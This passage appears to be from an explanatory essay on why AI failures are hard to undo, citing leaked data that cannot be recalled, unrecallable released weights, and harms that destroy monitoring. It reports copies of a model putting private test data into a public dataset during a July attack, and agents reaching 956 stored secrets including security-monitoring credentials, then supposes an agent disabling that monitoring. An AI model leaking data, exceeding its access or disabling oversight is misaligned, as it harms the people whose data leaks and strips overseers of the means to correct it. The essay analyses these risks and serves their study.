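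Information is also hard to take back. OpenAI could close its model's posting on GitHub, but it couldn't make the other participants forget the idea, which was harmless. During the July attack, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol put some private test data into a public dataset, and anyone who had downloaded the dataset could keep the data. If an agent published a company's payroll, deleting it an hour later might make little difference.

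A developer can withdraw a model only if it controls the copies. OpenAI could lock away its research model because it had never released it, and could replace GPT-4o because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, other people can keep running the faulty version for as long as they like. The developer can still repair all the copies connected to it at once, but not the others.

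Some harms also damage the means of repairing them. While the agents were inside OpenAI's research systems, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring, according to Axios. If an agent had used such credentials to disable the monitoring, it would have removed the detection that every later correction depends on. If the failure came at what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, nobody would be left to install new monitors.
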